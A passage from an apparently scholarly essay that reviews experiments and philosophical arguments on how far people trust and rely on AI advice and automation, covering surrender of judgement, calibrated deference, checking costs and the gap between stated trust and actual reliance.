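Judgement includes knowing when one has no basis for an answer. Shaw and Nave recorded whether people were right or wrong, but not whether they would have preferred not to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) made that preference their main measure in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people.

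Participants all got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that online text rarely mentions so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would produce a false answer, and it was wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, people could put each question to the model. About one request in ten failed, so the later experiments used wrong answers saved from the first. In the fourth study, the answer appeared automatically beside the question, as an AI summary does in a search engine.

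In some groups, participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for answering "I don't know".

| Study | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
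| 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI, people almost stopped saying "I don't know". They answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up a right answer, or one they could have reached, for a wrong one. In Study 2, people also rated their confidence. When no money was at stake, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

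This was a poor policy under the payment rule. People gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 3, people who had both the AI and money at stake got 16% of the questions right and declined 8%, so they got about 76% wrong and lost an average of roughly six cents a question. People without AI lost about half a cent a question.

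Money did help a little. People with money at stake asked the AI less often (4.53 times out of six in Study 3, down from 5.27) and got more answers right when they had access to it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but it did not in any of three studies. They conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their capacity for it, though experiments this short would not detect a loss of skill over months or years. The effect of money also fits older research they cite by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found that people over-relied on automated aids less when they were accountable for accuracy.

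One objection is that the participants were being sensible. Marcoccia and colleagues used a model that was nearly always wrong to rule out the explanation that people were delegating to a reliable tool, but the participants did not know it was unreliable. When the researchers put the same questions to three better models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Someone used to chatbots of that standard had some reason to think that an answer about a turtle was probably correct. It would be odd to say "I don't know" after receiving an answer that is probably correct, so participants who accepted a wrong answer may still have made a reasonable judgement about its source.

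The objection is weaker against the confidence ratings. A stranger's unexplained claim about a minor detail in an obscure film might justify a guess, but an average confidence of 76 out of 100 seems high for a source that participants could not test. Settling how much of the effect is reasonable would require an experiment with an AI that is usually right, and Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not run one.

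### Whether trust was the cause

Both sets of experiments are good evidence that access to an AI changes people's answers, because the researchers assigned access at random, but they did not assign trust at random. Marcoccia and colleagues did not measure trust, and they offer it as one of several possible explanations. Having an answer available may instead make people feel less reluctant to commit themselves, or the answer's fluency may remove the sense of uncertainty that would normally make them pause.

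Shaw and Nave measured trust only after the test, when participants had already worked through seven questions with the chatbot. In Study 1, nobody had told them which of its answers were wrong. Suppose a man thinks the ball costs ten cents, and the chatbot tells him the same. He submits that answer and comes away thinking the chatbot is capable and agrees with him, so he gives it a high score on the trust questions. Following the wrong answer raised his trust, but his responses would contribute to the odds ratio of 3.47 as evidence that trust leads people to follow wrong answers.

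The correlation could also arise because people who are bad at such puzzles both trust AI more and follow it more. This explanation has less support, because the correlations between trust, intelligence and the other traits in Study 1 were all small, at most 0.19 in size, so trust was not just a proxy for low ability. The order of measurement is a bigger problem. Researchers could fix it fairly easily by asking about trust before the test, as they commonly do with the propensity to trust, or by raising and lowering trust at random by telling people different things about the AI's record.

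### How many answers the AI changed

The figure of 79.8% also needs care because the chatbot's wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments were the ones that come to mind unaided. People working alone got 54.2% of the questions wrong, and many of them presumably gave the same wrong answers as the chatbot. Someone who would have said ten cents anyway counts as following the AI, although it did not change their answer.

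The results of Study 1 allow a rough estimate of the AI's own effect. Accuracy was 14.3 points lower when people had access to a wrong AI than when they had none, and they consulted it on 52.8% of those questions. If access made no difference on the questions where they left the chat closed, the whole drop came from the consultations, and accuracy on those fell by about 27 points (14.3 divided by 0.528). So out of 100 consultations in which the AI was wrong, people followed it in about 80, but they would otherwise have been right in only about 27 of those. In the rest they would have been wrong anyway, perhaps mostly with the same answer.

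Twenty-seven in 100 is still a large effect, and it may understate the AI's influence, since the AI could have replaced one wrong answer with another. But it is much smaller than 80, and it is the better figure for the claim that AI displaced people's judgement. Whether people gain or lose overall depends on how often the AI is right, which the next section works out from the same figures.

Shaw and Nave also define surrender by minimal scrutiny, but they inferred it from the answers people submitted. A participant who read the chatbot's explanation twice, tried the sum on paper and made the usual mistake would count as having surrendered. In Study 1, participants rejected wrong answers 20.2% of the time and right ones 7.3% of the time, so even without incentives they distinguished between the two to some extent.

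### What happens without feedback

The chatbot was wrong about half the time in Shaw and Nave's studies and nearly all the time in those of Marcoccia and colleagues. A good system is wrong far less often, so these experiments greatly exaggerate how often its users would be misled. They may not exaggerate how readily people follow an error. If the loop is real, people would probably check a good system less than a bad one, and might follow its rare errors even more readily.

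As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Shaw and Nave's experiments or a formal reply to them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest independent test, and it varies the AI's track record, so it also helps in judging the loop. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an advisor. In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer every time for some participants, half the time for others, and never for others. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

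In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one on which participants had been unsure. These are the shares who switched to the advisor's answer:

| Advisor's record in the first four conversations | With feedback after each question | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no difference. This supports the part of the loop in which hidden errors leave reliance high. In a third experiment, Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random. The last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the advisor always argued for a wrong answer to it. Among people who got feedback, 67% gave in to an advisor that had always been right before, and 21% to one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures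 were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The evidence gave less support to the start of the loop, in which good performance builds trust. Reliance was high from the first conversation and mostly fell when people saw errors, whereas it should begin low and climb if good performance builds trust. In the fourth experiment, which compared AI with human advisors, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation adopted its answer, before it had any record. A perfect record in the next three conversations raised that to 90% by the last one, which was not a significant increase. The pharmacist who checks everything for a few months before she relaxes may therefore be unusual. Many people seem to start with the level of reliance that she reaches later, perhaps because they have used other chatbots, in which case they may have gone through the loop before the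 experiment began.

"Trust" in the title of the paper by Jones and colleagues mostly means reliance, which they measured by whether people switched. They also asked people for their opinions of the advisor at the end, and the answers fit poorly with the claim that trust drives reliance. In the experiment without feedback, people rated the advisor that was always wrong as making more errors than the one that was always right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both equally often.

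In the third experiment, some participants had no conversation with the AI and saw only a line stating which answer was correct, labelled "The LLM Assistant says". Only 17% of them switched to the wrong answer on the last question, compared with 42% of those who talked it over with the AI. People who had given up their judgement to AI should have accepted the bare statement about as readily, but most participants who saw it ignored it when they were confident. Jones and colleagues had instructed the AI in the conversations to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to say false things. Most assistants have no such instructions. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's studies also gave a short explanation with every wrong answer, and some of the people who followed it may have thought about the explanation and found it convincing.

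## The view that well-placed trust serves autonomy

A self-employed carpenter with a tax return due could spend several weekends learning the rules and sorting her receipts, or she could let tax software do it. She may be running her life perfectly well if she accepts the software's entries without a thought, because she wants to pay what she owes and get back to making chairs, and she never wanted to understand depreciation. The view that trust makes people give up their own judgement implies instead that she should worry about each of those entries.

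This defence applies only to well-placed trust, meaning calibrated trust in something that serves the user's own ends. Its best support comes from philosophers, most of whom had governments, churches and doctors in mind. They discuss autonomy directly, whereas the relevant experiments measured accuracy, reliance and sometimes trust.

### Deferring for one's own reasons

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Joseph Raz asks how anyone can have a duty to put another person's judgement in place of their own. He answers that an authority is legitimate when it serves the people under it, and he sets two conditions. Under the "normal justification" condition, a person must do better at acting on the reasons she already has by trying to follow the authority than by not trying. Under the "independence" condition, getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. Raz says,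 for example, that he does well to follow laws on medicines that are based on expert advice, because experts know better than he does which drugs are dangerous, but that he may need to decide for himself whether to have a treatment.

He starts from the claim that people have reasons to act that don't depend on what anyone tells them, as the carpenter has reason to pay the right amount of tax. The ability to judge for oneself is valuable mainly because it helps people act on such reasons. People also do this in other ways, such as jumping back from a fire without deliberating, binding themselves with promises and setting alarm clocks. If following someone else works better than judging for oneself, it serves the same purpose. The follower has also used her own judgement in choosing whom to follow, so her "ultimate self-reliance is preserved".

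Because of the independence condition, this argument does not justify deferring about everything. Parents let children make poor choices so that they learn to choose. In some forms of marriage, only the couple may choose whom they marry. Raz adds that people are not fully themselves if agents, machines or superiors make too many of their decisions. So the carpenter can leave her receipts to the software, but she should be more reluctant to let it decide whether she takes on an apprentice, even if it forecasts her income better than she can.

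Tax software cannot impose duties, so only part of Raz's theory applies to it. His explanation of how someone can follow an authority without giving up self-reliance does apply, and he extends it to technical devices. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, finds an inconsistency in this explanation. It requires followers to reliably believe that the authority meets Raz's conditions, yet Raz elsewhere holds that a sound government has authority even over citizens who reject it. A defender of the carpenter can keep the belief requirement, because tax software doesn't need authority over people who don't want it.

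Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, objects that the theory trades one aspect of autonomy for another and leaves the conflict between authority and autonomy unresolved. That seems right about the carpenter, who gives up independent judgement about each receipt and gets more of the life she wants. For the view to hold, this trade must be good by her own standards, but it can still involve a loss of autonomy.

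### Believing a better source

The software also gives the carpenter beliefs, for example that her van counts as equipment. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) adapts the same theory to belief and argues that believing on authority is part of governing oneself well. She thinks even a GPS can be an authority in this sense.

*Epistemic Authority*, Baril's review of Zagzebski's book, lays out Zagzebski's argument. Nobody can test their own memory and senses without using them, so everyone has to trust their own faculties. Other people have similar faculties, so consistency requires some trust in them too. When some of them are more likely than oneself to be right about a subject, one should believe what they believe about it. Baril doubts the step from trusting oneself to trusting others, because Zagzebski defends self-trust as the way to avoid inner conflict, and that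 benefit gives a person no reason to trust anyone else. Software does not have human faculties anyway, so the carpenter's trust in it has to rest on its record.

The more contentious claim is that an authority's belief should replace one's own reasons, not just be added to them. The argument for this compares track records. Suppose the software files 98% of receipts correctly and the carpenter, working alone, would file 90% correctly. If she overrules the software whenever they disagree, she is back to 90%. If she overrules it in half of the disagreements, chosen with no special insight, she gets 94%. She does best by never overruling it, which gets her 98%.

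But sometimes she does have special insight. She may know that the brass hinges the software filed under materials were a birthday present for her brother. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that replacing all of one's reasons leads to problematic results, and this looks like one of them. Raz's own version works better here, because a directive displaces only the contrary reasons that the authority was supposed to take into account. The software had no information about the gift, so the carpenter can overrule it about the hinges and still defer to it about depreciation.

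Beliefs also differ from actions in that a person can suspend judgement. The philosopher Arnon Keren argued that when someone disagrees with an authority, suspending judgement may be safer than adopting its belief. Zagzebski replies that an authority can also advise people to suspend judgement, and that they should follow that advice. Her reply works when the authority is a good accountant, who will admit when a rule is unclear. It doesn't help someone using a chatbot that always produces an answer, like the one that almost stopped people from saying "I don't know" in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues.

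### Placing trust and endorsing dependence

Onora O'Neill argues in *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002) that people cannot avoid trusting someone, because nobody can check everything. A patient who distrusts her surgeon can consult the hospital's statistics, but then she has to trust whoever compiled them. People therefore need evidence of trustworthiness so that they can trust the right people for the right things. O'Neill does not treat more trust as a goal, since refusing trust can be just as intelligent as placing it. She prefers a Kantian idea of autonomy as acting on principles that everyone could adopt, rather than as mere independence, which a selfish or dishonest person can have in abundance. Such principles rule out deception and coercion, and so give people grounds to trust one another.

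Mehrotra and colleagues attribute to her the idea that appropriate trust involves "reasonable reliance on another's goodwill, competence, and reliability". Software can be competent and reliable, but goodwill has to come from the company that makes it. The carpenter may therefore have good evidence about the program's arithmetic but very little about the people who decided what it would recommend.

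Gerald Dworkin offers the most direct defence of dependence. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of one's deeper preferences and values. A person can want a cigarette and wish she didn't. She can also want to follow someone else's instructions and, on reflection, approve of that desire. Dworkin uses the example of Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Odysseus gave up his liberty for a while to carry out his own considered plan.

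If autonomy is this capacity, a person can rely on a system and remain autonomous as long as she would endorse the reliance on reflection and could change it if she did not. Dworkin adds that manipulation or deception must not have shaped that reflection. He also thinks of autonomy as a feature of a life more than of single acts, so the carpenter does not have to reflect on every receipt. But her endorsement has to be real, and philosophical argument alone cannot establish that it is. Researchers have begun to look for real endorsement in records of conversations between people and chatbots.

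### When checking pays

A person can trust a system and still check some of its work. Checking an output is worth the trouble when

chance of error × chance the check finds it × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose the software misfiles 2% of receipts, a check catches a mistake 80% of the time, and a mistake costs the carpenter $100 in tax and penalties. Checking one receipt saves her 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 = $1.60 on average. If the check takes $2 worth of her time, it is reasonable to skip it. If the software misfiled 5% of receipts, checking would save her $4 on average, and she should do it. She would break even at an error rate of 2.5%.

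The stakes matter as much as the error rate. At a 2% error rate, checking the van is worth $16 because a mistake there would cost $1,000, so the carpenter should look up the van but not the sandpaper. Raz similarly argues that people should investigate authorities more thoroughly when more depends on the result.

The rule leaves out some of the benefits of checking. By checking, the carpenter learns about the error rate, which she has to know before she can apply the rule, and stays familiar with the tax system. The rule also leaves out the risk that she will "correct" an entry that was right. How much checking is worthwhile depends, too, on what she cares about. Someone who enjoys understanding her own accounts may not mind the time it takes, so much more checking would be justified for her, even with the same software and error rate.

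### How good the system has to be

The cognitive surrender experiments look like evidence against this view, but they also allow an estimate of how reliable an AI must be before access to it helps. In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, accuracy was 45.8% without AI, 71.0% with access to a right AI and 31.5% with access to a wrong one. If the AI is right on a proportion p of the questions, access makes no difference to expected accuracy when

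71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) = 45.8

39.5p = 14.3

p ≈ 0.36

Access to the AI would therefore raise expected accuracy if the AI were right more than about 36% of the time. If it were right half the time, roughly as it was in the experiment, people would get about 51% of the questions right, five percentage points more than they did alone. If it were right 90% of the time, they would get about 67% right.

This assumes that people's behaviour does not change with p, which is unlikely. People who knew that an AI was usually right would probably consult it more often and overrule it less. If they copied every answer, their accuracy would equal the AI's. Their break-even point would then be 45.8%, slightly higher than in the experiment, but they would get 90% right with an AI that was right 90% of the time. Heavier reliance therefore increases both the harm from a bad system and the benefit from a good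 one.

The 36% figure is also specific to puzzles that trick most people. If people could get 90% right alone, copying an AI would help only if the AI got more than 90% right. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Wickens and Dixon that puts the threshold for automated aids much higher, at about 70 to 75% reliability, below which an aid may be worse than none.

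However, a participant who copied every answer from an excellent AI would score well without forming any judgement of her own, so accuracy alone does not show autonomy. Her score would count as a gain in autonomy only if she wanted right answers more than she wanted to work them out. That is plausible for the carpenter filing a tax return, but much less so for someone who does puzzles for pleasure. Shaw and Nave measured accuracy, reliance and trust, but did not ask what participants wanted from the task.

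### The cost of too little trust

People also lose out by refusing good help. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, often their own. Some experiments used forecasts of how well business school applicants would do. People who had seen the model perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. They had money riding on accuracy, so a simple wish to decide for themselves doesn't explain their choice very convincingly. The study mainly measured reliance, through the choice between forecasters.

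Later experiments suggest that aversion to algorithms depends largely on seeing them make errors, which may be why it rarely shows up among chatbot users who get no feedback. Berger and colleagues (2021), in *Watch Me Improve*, found no difference in how much people relied on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisors, but did find one once people were familiar with advisors that made mistakes. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that laypeople often gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice they thought came from a person.

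Zhang and colleagues describe the common explanation that people expect automation to be perfect and so give its errors too much weight. In one experiment they review, Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave everyone an aid that was right 75% of the time, but told different groups that it was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. The groups told 60% and 75% underestimated its reliability, while the group told 90% estimated it more accurately. Other studies in the review found that people tend to favour their own abilities over a system's, and that a person and an aid together can do worse than the aid alone.

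*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) provides a recent example of that last result. In the first of its two experiments, 208 people decided whether to close a school, which they were supposed to do if at least six inches of snow fell. An automated forecast pointed to the right decision either 70% or 90% of the time. People with the 90% forecast made significantly less accurate decisions than they would have by always following it, and they thought it was wrong about 16% of the time, though its actual error rate was 10%. They did report more trust than people with the 70% forecast, so trust rose with reliability.

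They followed the 90% forecast about 90% of the time, which is close to ideal, as Short treats it, only if people can tell which forecasts are wrong. If their refusals are unrelated to the errors, they will be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, compared with 90% if they always follow the forecast. For the same reason, people who followed the 70% forecast about 85% of the time were not clearly relying on it too much, although Short interprets it that way. Their refusals were not random, because the errors occurred only when the forecast was within two inches of the cut-off, where people were also more likely to disagree with it. But they still did not identify the errors well enough to be right more often than the 90% forecast.

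Sometimes the forecast came with the raw data behind it. About 78% of participants preferred this version, and more than half thought it was more accurate, though it wasn't. Their decisions were less accurate when they had the data. Perhaps the extra information made them feel more able to judge for themselves, which led them to overrule good advice.

None of these studies measured autonomy. Too little trust reduces a person's autonomy only when the lost time or accuracy would have served something they care about. The carpenter, for example, would lose autonomy if she redid all of the software's calculations and had no time left at the weekend to make chairs. Accepting help also does not always save effort. When Zhang and colleagues had 36 students sort shapes, even correct suggestions from an automated aid generally did not make the students' decisions more efficient.

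### Unknown reliability, other people's aims, and habit

Users often have no way to judge how reliable a system is. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people followed good and bad advisors about equally when they had no feedback. Raz would not call this legitimate deference. He holds that someone has authority over a matter only if an inquiry suited to its importance would reveal that they meet the conditions for authority. The inquiry can include other people's testimony, so the carpenter could read independent tests of tax software. Such information can change behaviour. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study of an aid for identifying combat targets, in which people who knew the aid's reliability trusted it and relied on it more than people who did not.

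Checking the software herself would take the carpenter a long time. In 100 randomly chosen receipts, with checks that catch 80% of mistakes, she would expect to find one or two errors if the software misfiled 2% of receipts and four if it misfiled 5%. That difference is small enough for chance to reverse it, and the checking would have taken $200 worth of her time. The reply therefore keeps the principle by limiting it to cases where the user, or someone she can consult, knows the error rate. In other cases, the view gives her no reason to trust the system.

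A provider's interests may also differ from the user's. The company behind the tax software might design it to recommend a paid service that the carpenter doesn't need. The philosophers' conditions exclude this kind of deference. Raz requires an authority to base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people who follow them, and he notes that a law on medicines written for the benefit of drug companies might have no authority over patients. A defender of the view could add that a conflict of interest need not affect everything a provider does. An accountant also wants fees, but her clients can trust her arithmetic while getting a second opinion on the services she sells. This reply is convincing for arithmetic, which someone can check, but weaker for recommendations with no agreed right answer, because a slight bias towards the provider might never show up as an error.

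The carpenter might also choose her software carefully and then use it for ten years without reconsidering it. Habit alone does not make her reliance irrational. *Against Deference to Authority* proposes that people can have justified habits of obeying the law, and that such habits still help them act on their reasons better than they would by deliberating. Dworkin could accept her habit too, provided the carpenter remains able to reconsider it and would drop it if she no longer endorsed it.

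But an update could double the software's error rate, and someone who had stopped checking its work would carry on as before. The carpenter could decide in advance to check a sample of receipts after every major update and every change in the tax law. This works only if she still knows enough about tax to recognise a mistake.

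## The view that circumstances decide reliance more than trust does

Suppose an insurance clerk has 80 claims to settle in a day, and software recommends a decision on each one. She thinks the software is bad at judging water damage. To overrule it, she has to write a justification, which takes ten minutes, and her manager counts the claims she closes. By mid-afternoon she is accepting recommendations she believes are wrong.

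On the third view, the clerk's case is ordinary. How much people rely on a system depends on workload, the difficulty of the task, risk, self-confidence, default settings and the lack of an alternative, and changing their trust makes little difference. Parasuraman and Riley took a more moderate position in *Humans and Automation* (1997). They wrote that trust, workload and risk can all influence whether operators switch automation on, but that these factors interact, and people differ so much that their choices are hard to predict.

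### Trust minus self-confidence

In 1994, Lee and Moray proposed that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job by hand. Suppose two plant operators both rate their trust in an automatic pump controller at 8 out of 10, but the first rates her confidence in running the pump herself at 9 and the second rates his at 5. Under this rule, she would run the pump by hand and he would use the controller, even though they trust it equally.

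First operator: 8 − 9 = −1, so she runs the pump by hand

Second operator: 8 − 5 = 3, so he uses the controller

A researcher who had only the trust scores would expect both operators to do the same thing. Under the rule, reliance can also change while trust stays the same. If the first operator returned from a long absence and rated her self-confidence at 6, the difference would be 2 and she would hand the pump over to the controller, even though her trust in it had not changed.

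The rule grew out of experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, which *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes. The experiments measured operators' trust and delegation, but not their autonomy. A statistical model based on each operator's trust and self-confidence over time, and on a personal bias for or against automation, accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used three automatic controllers. That is a very good fit, but trust doesn't explain all of it. The biases contributed too, and models of this type usually draw on earlier values, so some of the fit may come from operators continuing as before.

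Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, tested the rule on about 150 students. The students matched package codes on one half of a screen while dispatching trucks on the other half as soon as they were full. At two points they could choose to use an automatic alert for full trucks, which was right 86% of the time. Students who never chose the alert trusted it less than the rest, but those who chose it once trusted it about as much as those who chose it twice. The more often students chose the alert, the lower their self-confidence was and the smaller the gap between their self-confidence and their trust.

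However, the students rated their self-confidence about a point higher than their trust on average, and more than half of them still turned the alert on. This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the rule. Patton also cites a 2019 study by Wiczorek and Meyer in which people who trusted themselves more than the automation did not always work by hand. Perhaps an 8 for trust is not equivalent to an 8 for self-confidence. In that case, people would be more likely to use the automation the further their trust rating rose relative to their self-confidence rating, but the tipping point would not be where the two ratings are equal. Patton asked for the ratings after each choice to avoid influencing it, so students who had just managed without the alert may have felt more confident as a result.

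Lee and Moray's rule therefore only partly supports the third view. It explains why trust alone predicts so little, but under the rule, trust is still a cause of reliance, and self-confidence is also an attitude, not a circumstance.

### The correlation across people

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both stated trust and reliance (which they call "dependence"). The correlation across people was "quite low" on average. The average was 0.15 in an earlier version of the review, in Patton's dissertation, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squared, that means trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance. Individual results ranged from −0.23, in a study of 18 people by Lee and Moray, to 0.71, in a study of six.

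Trust was more closely related to monitoring. People who trusted a system more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31, or about 10% of the variation. This average comes from only a few small studies, but it suggests that trust may have more effect on whether people check a system than on whether they use it. If so, the first view, about people who stop checking, has more support than the 2% figure implies.

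Patton and Wickens also looked separately at experiments that varied how reliable the automation was. As reliability rose, people relied on the automation more, but their trust ratings rose twice as fast.

Trust can strongly affect how much each person relies on a system even when the correlation between trust and reliance across people is low. Suppose that as a controller improves, one operator's trust in it rises from 4 to 6 and her use of it rises from 70% to 90% of the time, while another operator's trust rises from 7 to 9 and his use rises from 20% to 40%. Both use the controller more as their trust grows, but the operator who trusts it more still uses it less. Lee followed the same operators over time, while the review's average comes from comparing different people, so the two results do not contradict each other. The average is a good reason not to use a trust questionnaire to identify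 the people who rely on a system most, but a weaker reason to think that trust has no influence on them.

### The Army aviators

A US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), compared trust with behaviour in 17 active-duty military aviators, who use automation in their work. They had an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four simulated trials of about five minutes, using a joystick in one hand and a mouse in the other to track a target, manage resources, handle communications and monitor the system at the same time.

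Automation could take over any of the four tasks. Aviators could switch it on unprompted, which the researchers counted as delegation, or after a prompt that appeared when performance on a task slipped, which counted as compliance. The researchers measured reliance as the share of time the automation was on. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about their propensity to trust automation. They rated their workload during the trials and filled in the 12-item checklist by Jian and colleagues after each one.

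Aviators with a higher propensity to trust also gave the automation higher trust scores after using it, but neither measure of trust predicted delegation, compliance or reliance. The task did predict delegation. Aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but communications in 25 and system monitoring in 24. Workload predicted compliance, with workload ratings averaging 20.8 when aviators followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Ranes and colleagues call the mismatch between trust scores and behaviour a "belief-behavior gap".

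Each additional 10% of automation use was associated with about one more point on the task score, but the aviators did not report a lower workload, possibly because they monitored the automation while it ran. Whether the automation was 70% or 90% reliable made no detectable difference to how much they used it. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough.

Delegation predicted reliance better than compliance did, with coefficients of 0.309 and 0.193. Automation tended to stay on longer when aviators had started it themselves than when they had accepted a prompt. Ranes and colleagues take this as a sign that agency matters, and recommend systems that preserve operators' autonomy. That may be good advice, but timing could also explain the result. An aviator can delegate a task in the first second of a trial, whereas a prompt comes only after performance has slipped,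 which leaves less time for the automation to run. A rough calculation from the two standard errors (0.041 and 0.052) also suggests that the difference between the coefficients could be due to chance.

The small sample also limits the main finding. Among 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so a study this size would usually miss one of 0.15. The repeated trials help somewhat, but they still come from the same 17 aviators. The results are therefore evidence against a strong link between trust and reliance, but not against a modest one. The study measured trust, reliance, compliance and delegation. Delegation shows who started the automation, which is relevant to control, but the study did not test whether using the automation increased or reduced the aviators' autonomy.

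### Reliance that changes while trust does not

In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) used a larger sample and asked about trust far more often. Their 80 participants judged whether pictures made of coloured squares were more blue or more orange. They answered, saw an automated aid's answer, and could then change their own. Over 300 pictures, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half of the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the others. Holland and colleagues measured reliance as the share of disagreements in which a participant switched to the aid's answer, and asked about trust every ten pictures.

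Reliance rose and fell with the aid's reliability, while stated trust barely changed in either group. The effect was small. Reliance rose by roughly ten percentage points in one group and fell by about fifteen in the other. The difference between these trends was statistically significant, but neither trend was significant on its own.

One possible reason people rely more on a better aid without trusting it more is that it tends to contradict them when they are already unsure. Suppose a participant gets 60 pictures out of 100 right by herself. A perfect aid contradicts her only on the 40 she got wrong, and she was probably less sure of those answers to begin with. An aid that is right half the time contradicts her on about 50, including about 30 she got right. She would then switch to the aid's answer more often with the perfect aid, even if she had learned nothing about either aid. If this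 is what happened, her reliance depended on how unsure she was about each picture rather than on her opinion of the aid.

Other research has also found gaps between trust and reliance. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites an experiment in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on AI but not how much they trusted it. In *Humans vs. Robots*, participants' trust scores were unrelated to how much they used a robot's pointing as a cue, as measured by where they looked. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* relied on AI partly to avoid having to ask a person, even though they complained of its invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics.

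### What drivers say and what they do

Surveys regularly find that people who trust autonomous vehicles more are more willing to use them. In *Does Trust Even Matter?*, Fink, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds when people make an actual choice. They surveyed 444 people about their trust in autonomous vehicles, then invited 72 of them, with high, moderate and low trust, to a laboratory to choose between a ride in an autonomous vehicle and one with a human driver. 97% chose the autonomous vehicle, regardless of their level of trust.

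Fink and colleagues point to curiosity and the immediate situation as influences on reliance, and both seem plausible. A person who distrusts driverless cars might well try one once in a university study and still refuse to let one take her children to school. The experiment measured trust and a single choice to rely, so it shows that low trust need not stop people from trying a system, but it can't show that trust would matter as little after many rides.

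*Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (2025) reports on 25 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself in the same way for everyone, but one group was told to keep their hands on the wheel and watch the road, while the other only had to be ready to take over. The first group held their hands higher on the wheel (3.60 against 2.45 on a five-point scale), but the groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly. The researchers treat high hands as a sign of low trust and conclude that questionnaires may miss some of what drivers feel. A simpler explanation is that the first group was following instructions. Hand position would then be a poor measure of trust, but the result would illustrate fairly well how an instruction can change behaviour without changing trust.

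Trust and reliance moved together in a third simulator study. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had 40 people drive the same stretch of motorway with an automated system, first in sunshine and then in riskier conditions. On the second drive it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the drivers believed that half their payment depended on how well they drove. They could watch videos throughout. Eight times during each drive, the researchers asked them aloud how much they currently trusted the system.

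| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Average number of manual takeovers | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the video | 42% | 27% |

These large changes support the claim that risk affects reliance, but they don't show whether it does so through trust. The rain and the money could have made drivers more cautious directly, while the swerves gave them a reason to trust the system less. Drivers took back control and watched the road more, so the study is also somewhat relevant to autonomy, although Ebinger and colleagues measured only trust and reliance.

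### How much circumstances explain

If trust accounts for 2% of the variation in reliance, some of the other 98% will come from habit, differences in skill and measurement error rather than from circumstances. The effect of circumstances has to be shown separately, and the evidence that workload affects reliance is mixed.

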